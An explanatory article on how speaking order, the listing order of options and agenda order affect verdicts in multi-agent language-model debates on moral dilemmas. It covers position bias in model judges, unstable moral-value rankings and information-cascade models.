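# Speaking order, position bias and agenda control in simulated moral deliberation

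## Three kinds of order in a simulated deliberation

In a simulated deliberation, researchers put the same question to several language models, pass the replies among them for a few rounds, and take one collective answer from the exchange. Most of the technical literature calls this multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early version that improved answers to arithmetic, school mathematics and factual questions. The field grew fast. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025.

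Some researchers now put moral questions to groups of models. Each model is called an agent, and the group's moral answer is called the verdict. The verdict ought to depend on the case and the arguments, but it may also depend on which agent answers first, where each reply appears on the page, and the order in which the group takes up questions.

### One dilemma, three agents

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. In one post, a 28-year-old man in Britain writes that his girlfriend wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida and calls it a dealbreaker. He doesn't want to go and wants to keep his savings for moving house. The researchers gave this post first to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then to Anthropic's Claude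 3.7 Sonnet and then to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, all models from early 2025.

Every agent starts with a block of instructions. In the version for two agents, the instructions give the agent a name ("Agent 1" or "Agent 2"), set the task, and list five permitted verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. The agent must state one verdict and defend it in no more than two paragraphs, and after the first round it must respond to the other agent's points. The discussion stops when the agents agree, or after four rounds. The instructions end by describing consensus as desirable but adding that "the number one priority is to determine the correct verdict", and the dilemma follows. Unlike other designs, this one does not assign each agent a personality or a moral view to argue from.

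Gemini went first and blamed the girlfriend, arguing that a holiday is an unreasonable thing to end a relationship over. Claude, with Gemini's reply in its input, found neither party at fault because they wanted different things. GPT-4.1 had both replies in its input and opened by agreeing with Claude. No model changed its verdict in round two. In round three Gemini switched to blaming both, arguing that the man could have looked harder for a compromise. In round four it joined the other two, and the group's verdict was that neither party was at fault.

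That verdict came by consensus. A majority vote after the first round would have produced the same verdict, two to one, with nine fewer replies. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes other forms of voting, including ranked voting, approval voting, and a cumulative vote in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers. The researchers could also have given the transcript to a judge, a separate model that reads it and picks an answer. Among the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues coded, 52.3% leave the decision to the group and 39.1% to a judge. A group may never reach consensus. In the two-agent debates where both models answered at once, between 9.4% and 17.4% of the dilemmas, depending on the pair, still had no agreed verdict after four rounds.

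### What each agent has in front of it

A language model takes in a text and writes a continuation. Claude could respond to Gemini because the researchers' software copied Gemini's reply into Claude's input. This is the usual arrangement. Motger and colleagues found that 94.7% of designs limit an agent's memory to the current discussion, usually by joining the earlier messages to the next prompt, and that 86.1% pass those messages on word for word. A protocol therefore specifies whose words go into whose input, when, and in what order. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system in which several agents grade chatbot answers, likewise defines its protocols as different methods of maintaining each agent's chat history.

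In a synchronous protocol, all agents answer at once in each round and then read one another's answers. In a round-robin protocol, they answer one after another, and each reads the earlier answers first. The table shows the latest replies each agent in the Disneyland run would have from the other two under each protocol. The synchronous column is hypothetical, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran synchronous debates only between pairs of models.

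| Round and agent | Synchronous | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, Gemini | none | none |
| Round 1, Claude | none | Gemini, round 1 |
| Round 1, GPT-4.1 | none | Gemini and Claude, round 1 |
| Round 2, Gemini | Claude and GPT-4.1, round 1 | Claude and GPT-4.1, round 1 |
| Round 2, Claude | Gemini and GPT-4.1, round 1 | Gemini, round 2; GPT-4.1, round 1 |
| Round 2, GPT-4.1 | Gemini and Claude, round 1 | Gemini and Claude, round 2 |

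*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a precise round-robin rule, in which each agent works from the current-round replies of agents who have already spoken and the previous-round replies of those who have not. Some designs also keep older messages in the input. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) do this in *When Order Matters* and point out that, in a debate with three agents and four rounds, only the first of the twelve replies is independent, because the other eleven come from a model that already has another agent's answer in its input. Under a synchronous protocol, all three opening replies are independent.

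Researchers usually choose the simultaneous form for the sake of independence. Chan and colleagues introduced theirs to "nullify the impact of the speaking order". They also compared it with the sequential form, using three agents and two rounds of discussion, on 80 questions where human annotators had decided which of two chatbot answers was better. The sequential version matched the humans on 60% of the questions and the simultaneous version on 55%. That gap is four questions, too few to rank the protocols. In the survey, 47.0% of the designs are simultaneous, 42.4% sequential and 8.0% a mixture, and few of the sequential studies treat the order of agents as something to control.

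### Speaking order, listing order, agenda order

Speaking order is the sequence in which agents contribute. In the Disneyland run it was Gemini, Claude, GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 had gone first, it would have had no reply from Claude to agree with in its opening. This might have mattered, because when Sachdeva and van Nuenen queried GPT-4.1 alone on all 1,000 dilemmas, it found neither party at fault in only 8 to 9% of them and blamed the other party in about three quarters. We can't tell from one transcript what it would have said about this couple, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that speaking order matters across the whole set of dilemmas.

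Listing order is the sequence in which finished texts or options appear in what a model reads. For example, a judge that receives the three opening replies about Disneyland could see Gemini's first or last, with the wording of all three unchanged. The printed instructions always list "poster at fault" first among the five verdicts, although the five could be listed in 120 different orders.

Agenda order is the order in which the group takes up options or questions. A researcher could split the Disneyland case into two questions: did the girlfriend do wrong by making the trip a condition, and did the man do wrong by refusing? The four pairs of answers correspond to four of the forum's verdicts (she alone, he alone, both, neither). If the group settles her conduct first, every agent's input includes that finding when the group discusses his, so it can influence how the agents judge him. Reversing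 the agenda would let the finding about him influence how they judge her. A group can also take up options in sequence, for instance by voting on "girlfriend at fault" against "neither at fault" and then putting the winner up against "both at fault". Sachdeva and van Nuenen offered all five verdicts together, so their runs have no agenda order.

Speaking order and listing order are easy to confuse because they normally change together in a round-robin debate, where each new turn is added at the bottom of the transcript. Changing the speaking order produces new texts, since each agent now replies to something else, while rearranging a list only moves existing texts. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction. They vary who speaks when, and they contrast this with *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which had agents answer independently and then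 varied the positions of those answers in what every agent read next.

That second experiment used a synchronous protocol, and order still affected the result. On reasoning tasks, the groups did better when the correct opening answers came at the end of the list. A synchronous protocol removes speaking order within a round because no agent sees another's reply from that round. Before the next round, however, the software has to paste the replies into each agent's input, and one of them has to come first. In the prompt used by Du and colleagues, a line introduces the other agents' solutions, which then follow one after another.

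The number of possible reply orders grows quickly with the number of agents. With three agents, each reads two replies, which can appear in two orders. Since the software can order each agent's list separately, a single round allows eight arrangements. With six agents, each reads five replies in any of 120 orders. The synchronous debates on the Reddit dilemmas all had two agents, each reading only one reply from the other, so they had a fixed list of verdicts but no list of rival replies. Adding a summariser, a model that condenses each round for the others, does not remove the problem, because it must also read the replies in some order.

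### Order invariance

A deliberation is order-invariant when, with the agents, the dilemma and the instructions fixed, the probability of each verdict is the same under every order. In symbols, P(v | r) = P(v | s) for every verdict v and every two orders r and s, where an order may be one of speakers, listed texts or agenda items. The instructions are hard to keep entirely fixed, because the round-robin instructions tell each agent whether it goes first or second. Swapping the speakers therefore also changes a line of the instructions, and it is simplest to count that line as part of the order.

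The definition uses probabilities because the same input can lead to different replies. Most models pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature governs how much. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran their models at temperature 1, where the randomness is considerable. Suppose a group blames the girlfriend with probability 0.7 under either of two orders, and otherwise blames nobody. If it is run once under each order, the two verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though order has no influence. Now suppose the probability is 0.9 under one order and 0.6 under the other, which is a large effect. Two single runs will again differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Telling the two situations apart therefore requires repeated runs under each order.

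Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once to save cost, and they acknowledge that individual dilemmas could come out differently if rerun. Totals over 1,000 dilemmas are steadier. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 77.1%, 76.3% and 75.3% of cases in three solo runs. But their data also contain a larger gap that order cannot explain. In the opening round of a synchronous debate, before GPT-4.1 had read anything from its opponent, it blamed the other party in 78.8% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 84.9% when paired with Gemini. The printed instructions for the two pairings differ at most in the agent's number. An order effect of five or six points in this setting would be hard to distinguish from whatever caused that gap.

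The overall share of each verdict can also stay the same while verdicts on individual dilemmas change. Two speaking orders might each clear the poster in 700 of 1,000 dilemmas but disagree about which 700, so order invariance would fail for many of the people who wrote in. Xu and colleagues used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so a group almost always reaches the same verdict on a dilemma under a given order. Sensitivity to order then appears on a single dilemma as a change from one verdict to another.

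If two speaking orders lead to different verdicts, we can tell which order is better only if we have a way to score the verdicts. This is straightforward for questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues used 798 multiple-choice questions from four test collections, and could report which speaking order gave more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues could sort replies into correct and incorrect before arranging them. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so although the instructions in the Reddit study call for "the correct verdict", there is nothing to check it against. The forum's own comments are a poor substitute, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose, from 3,272 posts, the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. A score based on the most common comment would measure how closely the agents resemble a divided group of commenters. The rate of agreement among the agents is also a poor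 score, because an order in which every later agent copied the first would score highest.

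## Position bias: how the order of options on the page changes a model's judgement

Position bias is an order effect in which a model's judgement depends on where an option appears, even though its wording stays the same. The swap test can detect it in moral verdicts, which have no answer key. Suppose a judge reads two replies to the Disneyland dilemma, with A above B. The researcher records its choice, then starts afresh with B above A. The replies are the same both times, so if the judge regularly prefers A in one arrangement and B in the other, the arrangement is responsible.

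Two measures summarise a swap test over many pairs. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text in both orders. Preference fairness is how evenly the remaining pairs divide between those where the judge picked whichever text came first and those where it picked whichever came second. A judge that changes its choice on 30 pairs out of 100 has a position consistency of 70%. If it picked the first position on 15 of those pairs and the second on the other 15, it is unreliable but favours neither position. If it picked the second position on all 30, whoever arranges the texts can steer the judge by placing the text they favour second.

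Researchers noticed position bias soon after they began to use models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues described the problem and suggested running each comparison in both orders. Wang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) that verdicts can change when two responses trade places. Shi and colleagues systematically compared judges in 2025. According to Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the Shi group found that the quality gap between two responses affects position bias considerably, while the difference in their length does not. Later studies have measured the bias of individual judges, and their results don't all agree.

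### A model with a position term

The usual way to measure position bias extends a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, and the chance that one option beats another depends on the gap between their scores. Adding a term for position gives two formulas:

P(A wins, listed first) = σ(g + k)

P(A wins, listed second) = σ(g − k)

Here g is A's score minus B's, and k is the judge's position coefficient. Position favours the first option when k is positive and the second when k is negative, and it has no effect when k = 0. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a probability.

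A judge that slightly prefers A, with a gap of 0.3, would pick A 57% of the time if position made no difference. If the judge also favours the second position by 0.57, so that k = −0.57, A's chance of winning is σ(0.3 − 0.57) = σ(−0.27), or 43%, when it comes first and σ(0.3 + 0.57) = σ(0.87), or 70%, when it comes second. Over many runs, most verdicts go to B in the first arrangement and to A in the second, though neither text has changed.

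The majority verdict flips whenever the position coefficient is larger in absolute value than the gap. The table shows the same judge, with k = −0.57, as the gap widens.

| Gap in A's favour | A wins when listed first | A wins when listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 64% | 28 points |
| 0.3 | 43% | 70% | 27 points |
| 1 | 61% | 83% | 22 points |
| 2 | 81% | 93% | 12 points |
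| 4 | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

The judge is equally biased in every row. Because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, the same bias changes the probability a lot in an even contest and hardly at all in a lopsided one. Bias is therefore more likely to change the verdict in close cases, where the probability moves further and starts nearer to one half. This fits what the Shi group found about quality gaps.

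Moral test sets tend to consist of close cases, since researchers pick hard dilemmas. But a dilemma that divides people may not divide a model. GPT-4.1's solo verdicts on the disputed Reddit posts leaned heavily one way, which suggests that many of the posts were not close calls for it. Researchers therefore can't use human disagreement to tell how close the options are for the model, which is the gap that matters.

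### The size and direction of the bias

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated position coefficients for three judges that compared machine-written summaries of news articles from the SummEval collection. Each judge read the pairs in both orders and could declare a tie. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favours the option in second place. The paper's model adds the coefficient to one option's score and subtracts it from the other's. Doubling the estimates therefore puts them on the scale of k above, as −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70. GPT-4o-mini's bias is double the one in the worked example, so with a gap of 0.3, A would win 30% of its decided comparisons in first place and 81% in second.

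Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the two texts swapped places. On 794 of them it chose whichever text came second both times, on one it chose whichever came first both times, and the rest followed neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, choosing the second position both times on 273 and the first on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs, choosing the second position both times on 68 and the first on 38, so it was more consistent than the other two models and favoured the second position less strongly.

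Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted a position term for fifteen judges on a different task. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew which answers were better, and had each judge compare the answers in both orders. Three of the judges also appear in the SummEval comparison. The table shows both sets of estimates on the scale of k.

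| Judge | Zhang, Meng and colleagues, news summaries | Xu, Zeng and colleagues, factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | +0.05 |

The first two judges behave much alike in both settings, but Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from an overwhelming preference for second place to none. A third study, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 410,000 judgements of chatbot answers from 21 judges, in both orders, and counted Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five order-sensitive judges in its robustness tests. So the +0.05 may be an outlier, and it rests on only three sets of 30 answers. Alternatively, position may affect a judge mainly when the options are hard to tell apart, as two summaries of one article can be, and less when one answer is made of false statements. If so, a single coefficient per judge is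 too simple, because it assumes position has the same effect on easy and hard pairs. Either way, a coefficient from one task is weak evidence about the same judge on moral dilemmas.

The direction of the bias varies too. Ten of the fifteen judges had a coefficient above zero, favouring first place, and five had one below, with values from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for a small coding model. Capable models were also biased, with coefficients of +1.18 for GPT-4.1 (one of the agents in the Disneyland debate), +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8. All three still picked out the best answers without error because the quality gaps in that test were wide. They would not have that protection in dilemmas where the gaps are narrow.

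### Longer lists

In most moral tests the model chooses from a list of verdicts, and a verdict's position in the list can also affect the choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues studied a similar task, in which a judge reads one text and scores it from 1 to 5, with a description of each score in the prompt. They listed the five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge unaffected by position would therefore choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B chose the score in first place 26.4% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the one in last place 29.3% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout. All six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

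Position bias in such a list looks like an opinion. The Reddit debates listed "poster at fault" first, so an agent with GPT-OSS-20B's bias toward the first option would blame posters a little too often. Its replies wouldn't reveal the bias, because it would defend the verdict with ordinary arguments. The order never changed, so the debates can't show whether this happened.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues also found that when one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria shifted the scores in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, a criterion's average moved by 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A researcher who asks a judge to rate an argument for harm and then for fairness could get the same effect even if the score options are perfectly balanced.

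These shifts also changed which responses ranked highest. The researchers ranked four candidate responses per prompt twice, once using a fixed order of score options and once using the average over the ten sequences. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. Some of those changes may only be broken ties, since a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores and several candidates can share the highest. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top pick on 21% to 38% of prompts.

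### Limits on estimating and removing the bias

If a judge sees the texts in only one order, its choices reveal only the sum g + k, so a text may have won because the judge prefers it or because of its position. If the judge sees both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds (the quantities inside σ) gives the gap g, and half their difference gives the position coefficient k.

Cai and colleagues show that position bias can be measured without showing any pair twice, as long as the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named option comes first each time. The three log-odds are (a − b + k), (b − c + k) and (c − a + k), where a, b and c are the options' scores and k is the bias toward the first option. The scores cancel, so the sum is 3k. If the three scores are nearly equal, a judge with a positive k will prefer A to B, B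 to C and C to A, a cycle caused only by the order of presentation.

Position is unusual among judge biases in that it can be measured this way, because the same text can appear in either place. Judges also tend to prefer elaborate answers, but ordinary comparisons can't show how much of a win comes from elaboration rather than quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this by showing that if you add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from the judge's preference for elaboration, every predicted choice stays the same. Across 48 sets of real judgements, the data contained no information about the split between the two, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Only a different design worked, in which the same content appeared in a terse and an elaborate version.

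Correcting a judge for position bias therefore does not remove its other biases. In the factual-answer test, the judges found 61% of the truly best answers whether or not they judged each pair in both orders and took a majority, because they still preferred elaborate answers. In a moral deliberation, the gap g that remains after correcting for position may still partly reflect a preference for polish.

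Averaging the two orders also does not recover the underlying preference, as Cai and colleagues point out. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, k = −4.70. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, A would win 73% of the time if position had no effect. With the position effect, A wins 2% of the time when placed first and almost always when placed second, for an average of 51%. Averaging keeps either text from gaining an advantage from its position, but it also removes nearly all of the judge's preference for A.

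In the scoring experiments, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the options, but this only reduced the spread of the position effect from 0.377 to 0.373 on their scale. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased the spread. Their best prompt, which included worked examples for both ends of the scale, cut it by about a third. Changing the temperature made no difference.

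### Seven moral principles in two listing orders

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran the swap test on one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour. Each sentence describes a breach of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The researchers used ratings from an online panel to sort the sentences into six blocks by severity, with one sentence per principle in each block. Seven principles make 21 pairs. For each pair, a model read two sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and had to answer with the number of the morally worse one. The researchers then swapped the order of the sentences and repeated the question.

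Wasson and colleagues tested five models between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Testing each model on six blocks in two listing orders gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the next thing it would write, rather than collecting replies and counting them. This method returns identical values for identical prompts, so a difference between the two listing orders can't come from random variation between runs.

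For each set, they tested whether the choices fit a ranking of the seven principles. A ranking must be transitive, so if breaking X is worse than breaking Y, and breaking Y is worse than breaking Z, then breaking X must be worse than breaking Z. Their weakest test, the weak utility model, requires a single ranking in which, for every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked violation as worse with a probability of at least one half. A set fails if any three principles form a cycle. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. GPT-5.2 passed in 10 of its 12 sets and DeepSeek in 9.

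Fewer sets passed two harder tests. The first required a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. The second allowed a model to switch between several rankings from one choice to the next, and 13 sets fitted such a mixture.

Thirty-six out of 60 is far better than chance, since only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to settle 21 pairs, or 0.24%, are consistent with a ranking. But a model can pass without weighing the principles. If the seven sentences always appear in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" produces a perfectly consistent ranking, because the first principle beats the other six, the second beats the five after it, and so on. Reversing the sequence reverses that model's ranking. Passing in one listing order is therefore little evidence that a model is weighing the principles unless the reverse order gives the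 same ranking.

Models seldom gave the same result under both listing orders. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and block, which gives 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, the ranking changed or, where no ranking existed, the pattern of circular choices changed. In 8, the choices passed the weakest test under one order and failed it under the other. GPT-5.2 kept the same result in three of its six blocks and DeepSeek in one. Gemini, Grok and Llama did not keep the same result in any block.

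Grok's fourth block is an extreme case. With the seven sentences in their original order, Grok ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel as the worst act, followed by a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. A man cancelling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman came second from last. With the order reversed, Grok ranked cancelling the blind date as the worst act and put running over the squirrel and eating the pizza in the last two places.

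The figure of 26 out of 30 needs careful reading, though, because a ranking counts as different if just two neighbouring options trade places. A set contains 21 pairs, and a small position effect can push the closest of them past one half without reversing the others. The figure shows that complete rankings rarely stayed the same when the order was reversed, but not that most individual choices flipped. Some preferences were fairly steady. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, although it came last four times in the reversed order and never in the original.

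The severity ratings of sentences within a block differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale, and the panel rated the breach of physical care as more severe than the breach of loyalty in every block. A ranking may therefore reflect how bad each act was rather than how much the model values each principle. This weakens any claim about what these models value most, but it doesn't affect the comparison between listing orders, since both orders use the same sentences. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of scenarios, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models shift more.

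### A ranking that exists only in the average

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before they describe its values. Wasson and colleagues tried this by taking the mean of each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models, all but Llama, passed both the weakest test and the test for a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. The result also resembled earlier findings for language models and for people. Yet the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, and Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 sets.

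A made-up example with three wrongs, X, Y and Z, shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that the model calls the first-named wrong the worse one.

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listing order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | circle |
| The other order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | circle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | X, then Y, then Z |

Neither order yields a ranking, but the average of the two does. On the mixture test, averaging can turn failures into a pass but can never turn a set of passes into a failure, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. On the weakest test, averaging can change the result in either direction.

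Wasson and colleagues call the averaged hierarchy an artefact. This is right as a warning about single verdicts, because a group discussing a dilemma sees it in only one arrangement, and the average doesn't predict what the group will conclude from that arrangement. The average may still be informative when position bias is the disturbance, since averaging two opposite orders cancels much of the bias and may give a result closer to the model's real leaning than either order alone. But their average also pools six blocks that describe different acts, so it hides changes in content as well as position.

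The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, because the researchers couldn't extract the probabilities of "1" and "2" after a model had deliberated. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide these probabilities. Other researchers have found that models reach different conclusions when they are allowed to elaborate first. Agents in a simulated deliberation write paragraphs, so their verdicts might be steadier than these one-character answers.

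The scoring experiments give some reason to doubt that reasoning removes position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues required the judges they tested to write detailed feedback before giving a score, and the judges still showed position bias. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium, their statistic for the bias on short stories fell from 151 to 43, but it rose to 58 at high effort. Any value above 9.49 is significant. Reasoning therefore reduced the bias in that model without removing it, though the texts were stories, not moral dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues consider it an open question whether reasoning would give the moral choices a more consistent structure.

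## Speaking first: how early verdicts shape later ones

When agents answer in turn, everyone after the first speaker reads at least one verdict before giving their own. An agent who is unsure about a case has good reason to give weight to earlier verdicts. But even when each agent does this sensibly, the group can settle on a wrong answer and stay there.

### Information cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained how early decisions can shape later ones. Abhijit Banerjee independently built a similar model at about the same time.

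Suppose eleven people must decide whether a defendant is guilty, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the truth 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

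Anna speaks first and follows her signal. Ben speaks next. If his signal matches Anna's verdict, he agrees with her. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel and he follows his own, so his verdict reveals his signal in both cases. Suppose Anna and Ben both said "guilty" but Carla's signal points to innocence. Her signal cancels one of theirs, and the one left over still makes guilt 70% likely, so Carla says "guilty". She would also have said "guilty" if her signal had pointed to guilt. Dev therefore learns nothing new from her verdict and is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and repeat the verdict before them.

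Anna and Ben are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their signals cancel, and Carla is in the same position Anna was. If the line is long, the chance that the group ends in the correct cascade is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. The table compares this with a vote in which everyone announces their signal at once and the majority wins.

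| People | Majority right, speaking in turn | Majority right, voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 51 | 84.5% | 99.9% |

As groups grow, those that vote at once become almost always right, while those that speak in turn stop improving, because a cascade of fifty people can rest on the evidence of two. With three people, speaking in turn doesn't make the majority verdict less accurate, because Carla ignores her signal only when Anna and Ben already agree, and then her vote couldn't change the majority. Most simulated deliberations have about three agents, so this kind of rational deference would do them little harm if the agents were equally reliable and their evidence independent.

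The figures depend on what people do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin, which lowers the long-run chance of a correct cascade to about 75%, because Ben's verdict no longer reveals his signal for certain. They also show that cascades are fragile. Even after a thousand people have followed one another, a small piece of public evidence can change the next person's mind, because everyone knows how little evidence the cascade contains.

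The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt looked for cascades in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Volunteers privately drew a ball from one of two urns and then guessed, in turn, which urn was in use. Many followed earlier guesses that contradicted their own draw.

Agents in a simulated deliberation read each other's arguments as well as verdicts, which should help them correct an early mistake. If people deciding in sequence could see all the earlier signals, enough contrary evidence would eventually reverse a mistaken trend. But an agent that follows an earlier verdict also writes a paragraph defending it, so the transcript doesn't show which arguments came from independent judgement.

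### Choosing who speaks first

When some members of a group are better informed than others, the order in which they speak affects how much of their information the group hears. The Sanhedrin, the rabbinical court described in the Talmud, had its lesser judges speak first in capital cases so that senior judges would not sway them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, asked whether this is the best order.

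In their model, each expert speaks once and wants to look well informed. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong consensus concludes that the signal is probably wrong and repeats the consensus to protect their reputation. An expert who is right with probability r reveals their signal honestly only while the group's estimate of the probability of guilt lies between 1 − r and r. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time stops adding information once the group is more than 70% sure either way. Language models have no careers to protect, but in this model an expert who only wanted to be right would behave in the same way.

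The lesser-judges-first rule can fail with only four experts. In one of the paper's examples, their signals are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. A guilty signal from each multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.67, 1.8, 2.78 and 5, and an innocent signal divides the odds by the same amount. Suppose the best expert has an innocent signal and the others have guilty ones. The combined evidence favours guilt, because 1.67 × 1.8 × 2.78 is 8.3, which is more than 5.

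If the experts speak from weakest to strongest, the two weakest say "guilty" and bring the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of guilt. At those odds the 73.5% expert would say "guilty" whatever their signal, so the group learns nothing from that verdict. The best expert then says "innocent", which moves the odds to 5 to 3 in favour of innocence, and the group acquits. If the two strongest experts swap places, the best expert says "innocent" before the 73.5% expert speaks. The odds are then close enough that the 73.5% expert's verdict depends on their signal, and the group correctly convicts.

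Putting the best expert first is no safer, because unless that expert knows more than all the others combined, nobody afterwards has a reason to contradict them, and the group does no better than its best member alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues found the same thing in their model and called such experts fashion leaders. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that sometimes no order brings out all the useful information. Making one member better informed can leave the committee worse off, because others then defer to that member too early.

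When guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, having everyone report at once solves the problem in this model. Speaking in turn can be better when opinion already leans one way. If the group is so sure of guilt that a weak expert would never dissent, a strong expert who speaks first and argues for innocence can bring opinion close enough to even for the weak expert's evidence to matter.

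Both models assume that there is a correct answer and that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. A moral dilemma may have no correct answer, and language models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. The models are still useful for working out how much deference is reasonable, though real groups may defer more. Xu and colleagues cite Suzanne Weisband's 1992 research on face-to-face and computer-mediated groups for the claim that who speaks first often matters more in human teams than who has the best information.

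### The Reddit debates in both protocols

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran both protocols on the same 1,000 Reddit dilemmas, so their study shows what changes when agents read one another's verdicts before answering. The three models differed even when judging alone, with Gemini blaming the person who wrote the post far more often than GPT-4.1 did. The table averages three solo runs per model and leaves out the few cases in which a model asked for more information.

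| Solo verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party at fault | 76% | 52% | 27% |
| Poster at fault | 6% | 15% | 39% |
| Both at fault | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| Neither at fault | 9% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini's verdicts also depended on the instructions. When told it would be deliberating with another agent, Gemini blamed the other party in 51 to 52% of dilemmas in its opening reply, before it had read anything from its partner. This was nearly twice its solo rate. Its opening verdict matched its solo verdict on only 53 to 54% of dilemmas, compared with 85 to 87% for GPT-4.1 and 71 to 78% for Claude. Gemini's solo verdicts are therefore a poor guide to what it would say if it spoke first in a debate.

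In the synchronous debates, the two agents often agreed in the opening round. When they disagreed, some models revised their verdicts much more often than others.

| Pair, answering at once | Agreed in round one | Share of dilemmas on which each changed its opening verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
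| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, which suggests it would be the hardest of the three models to influence.

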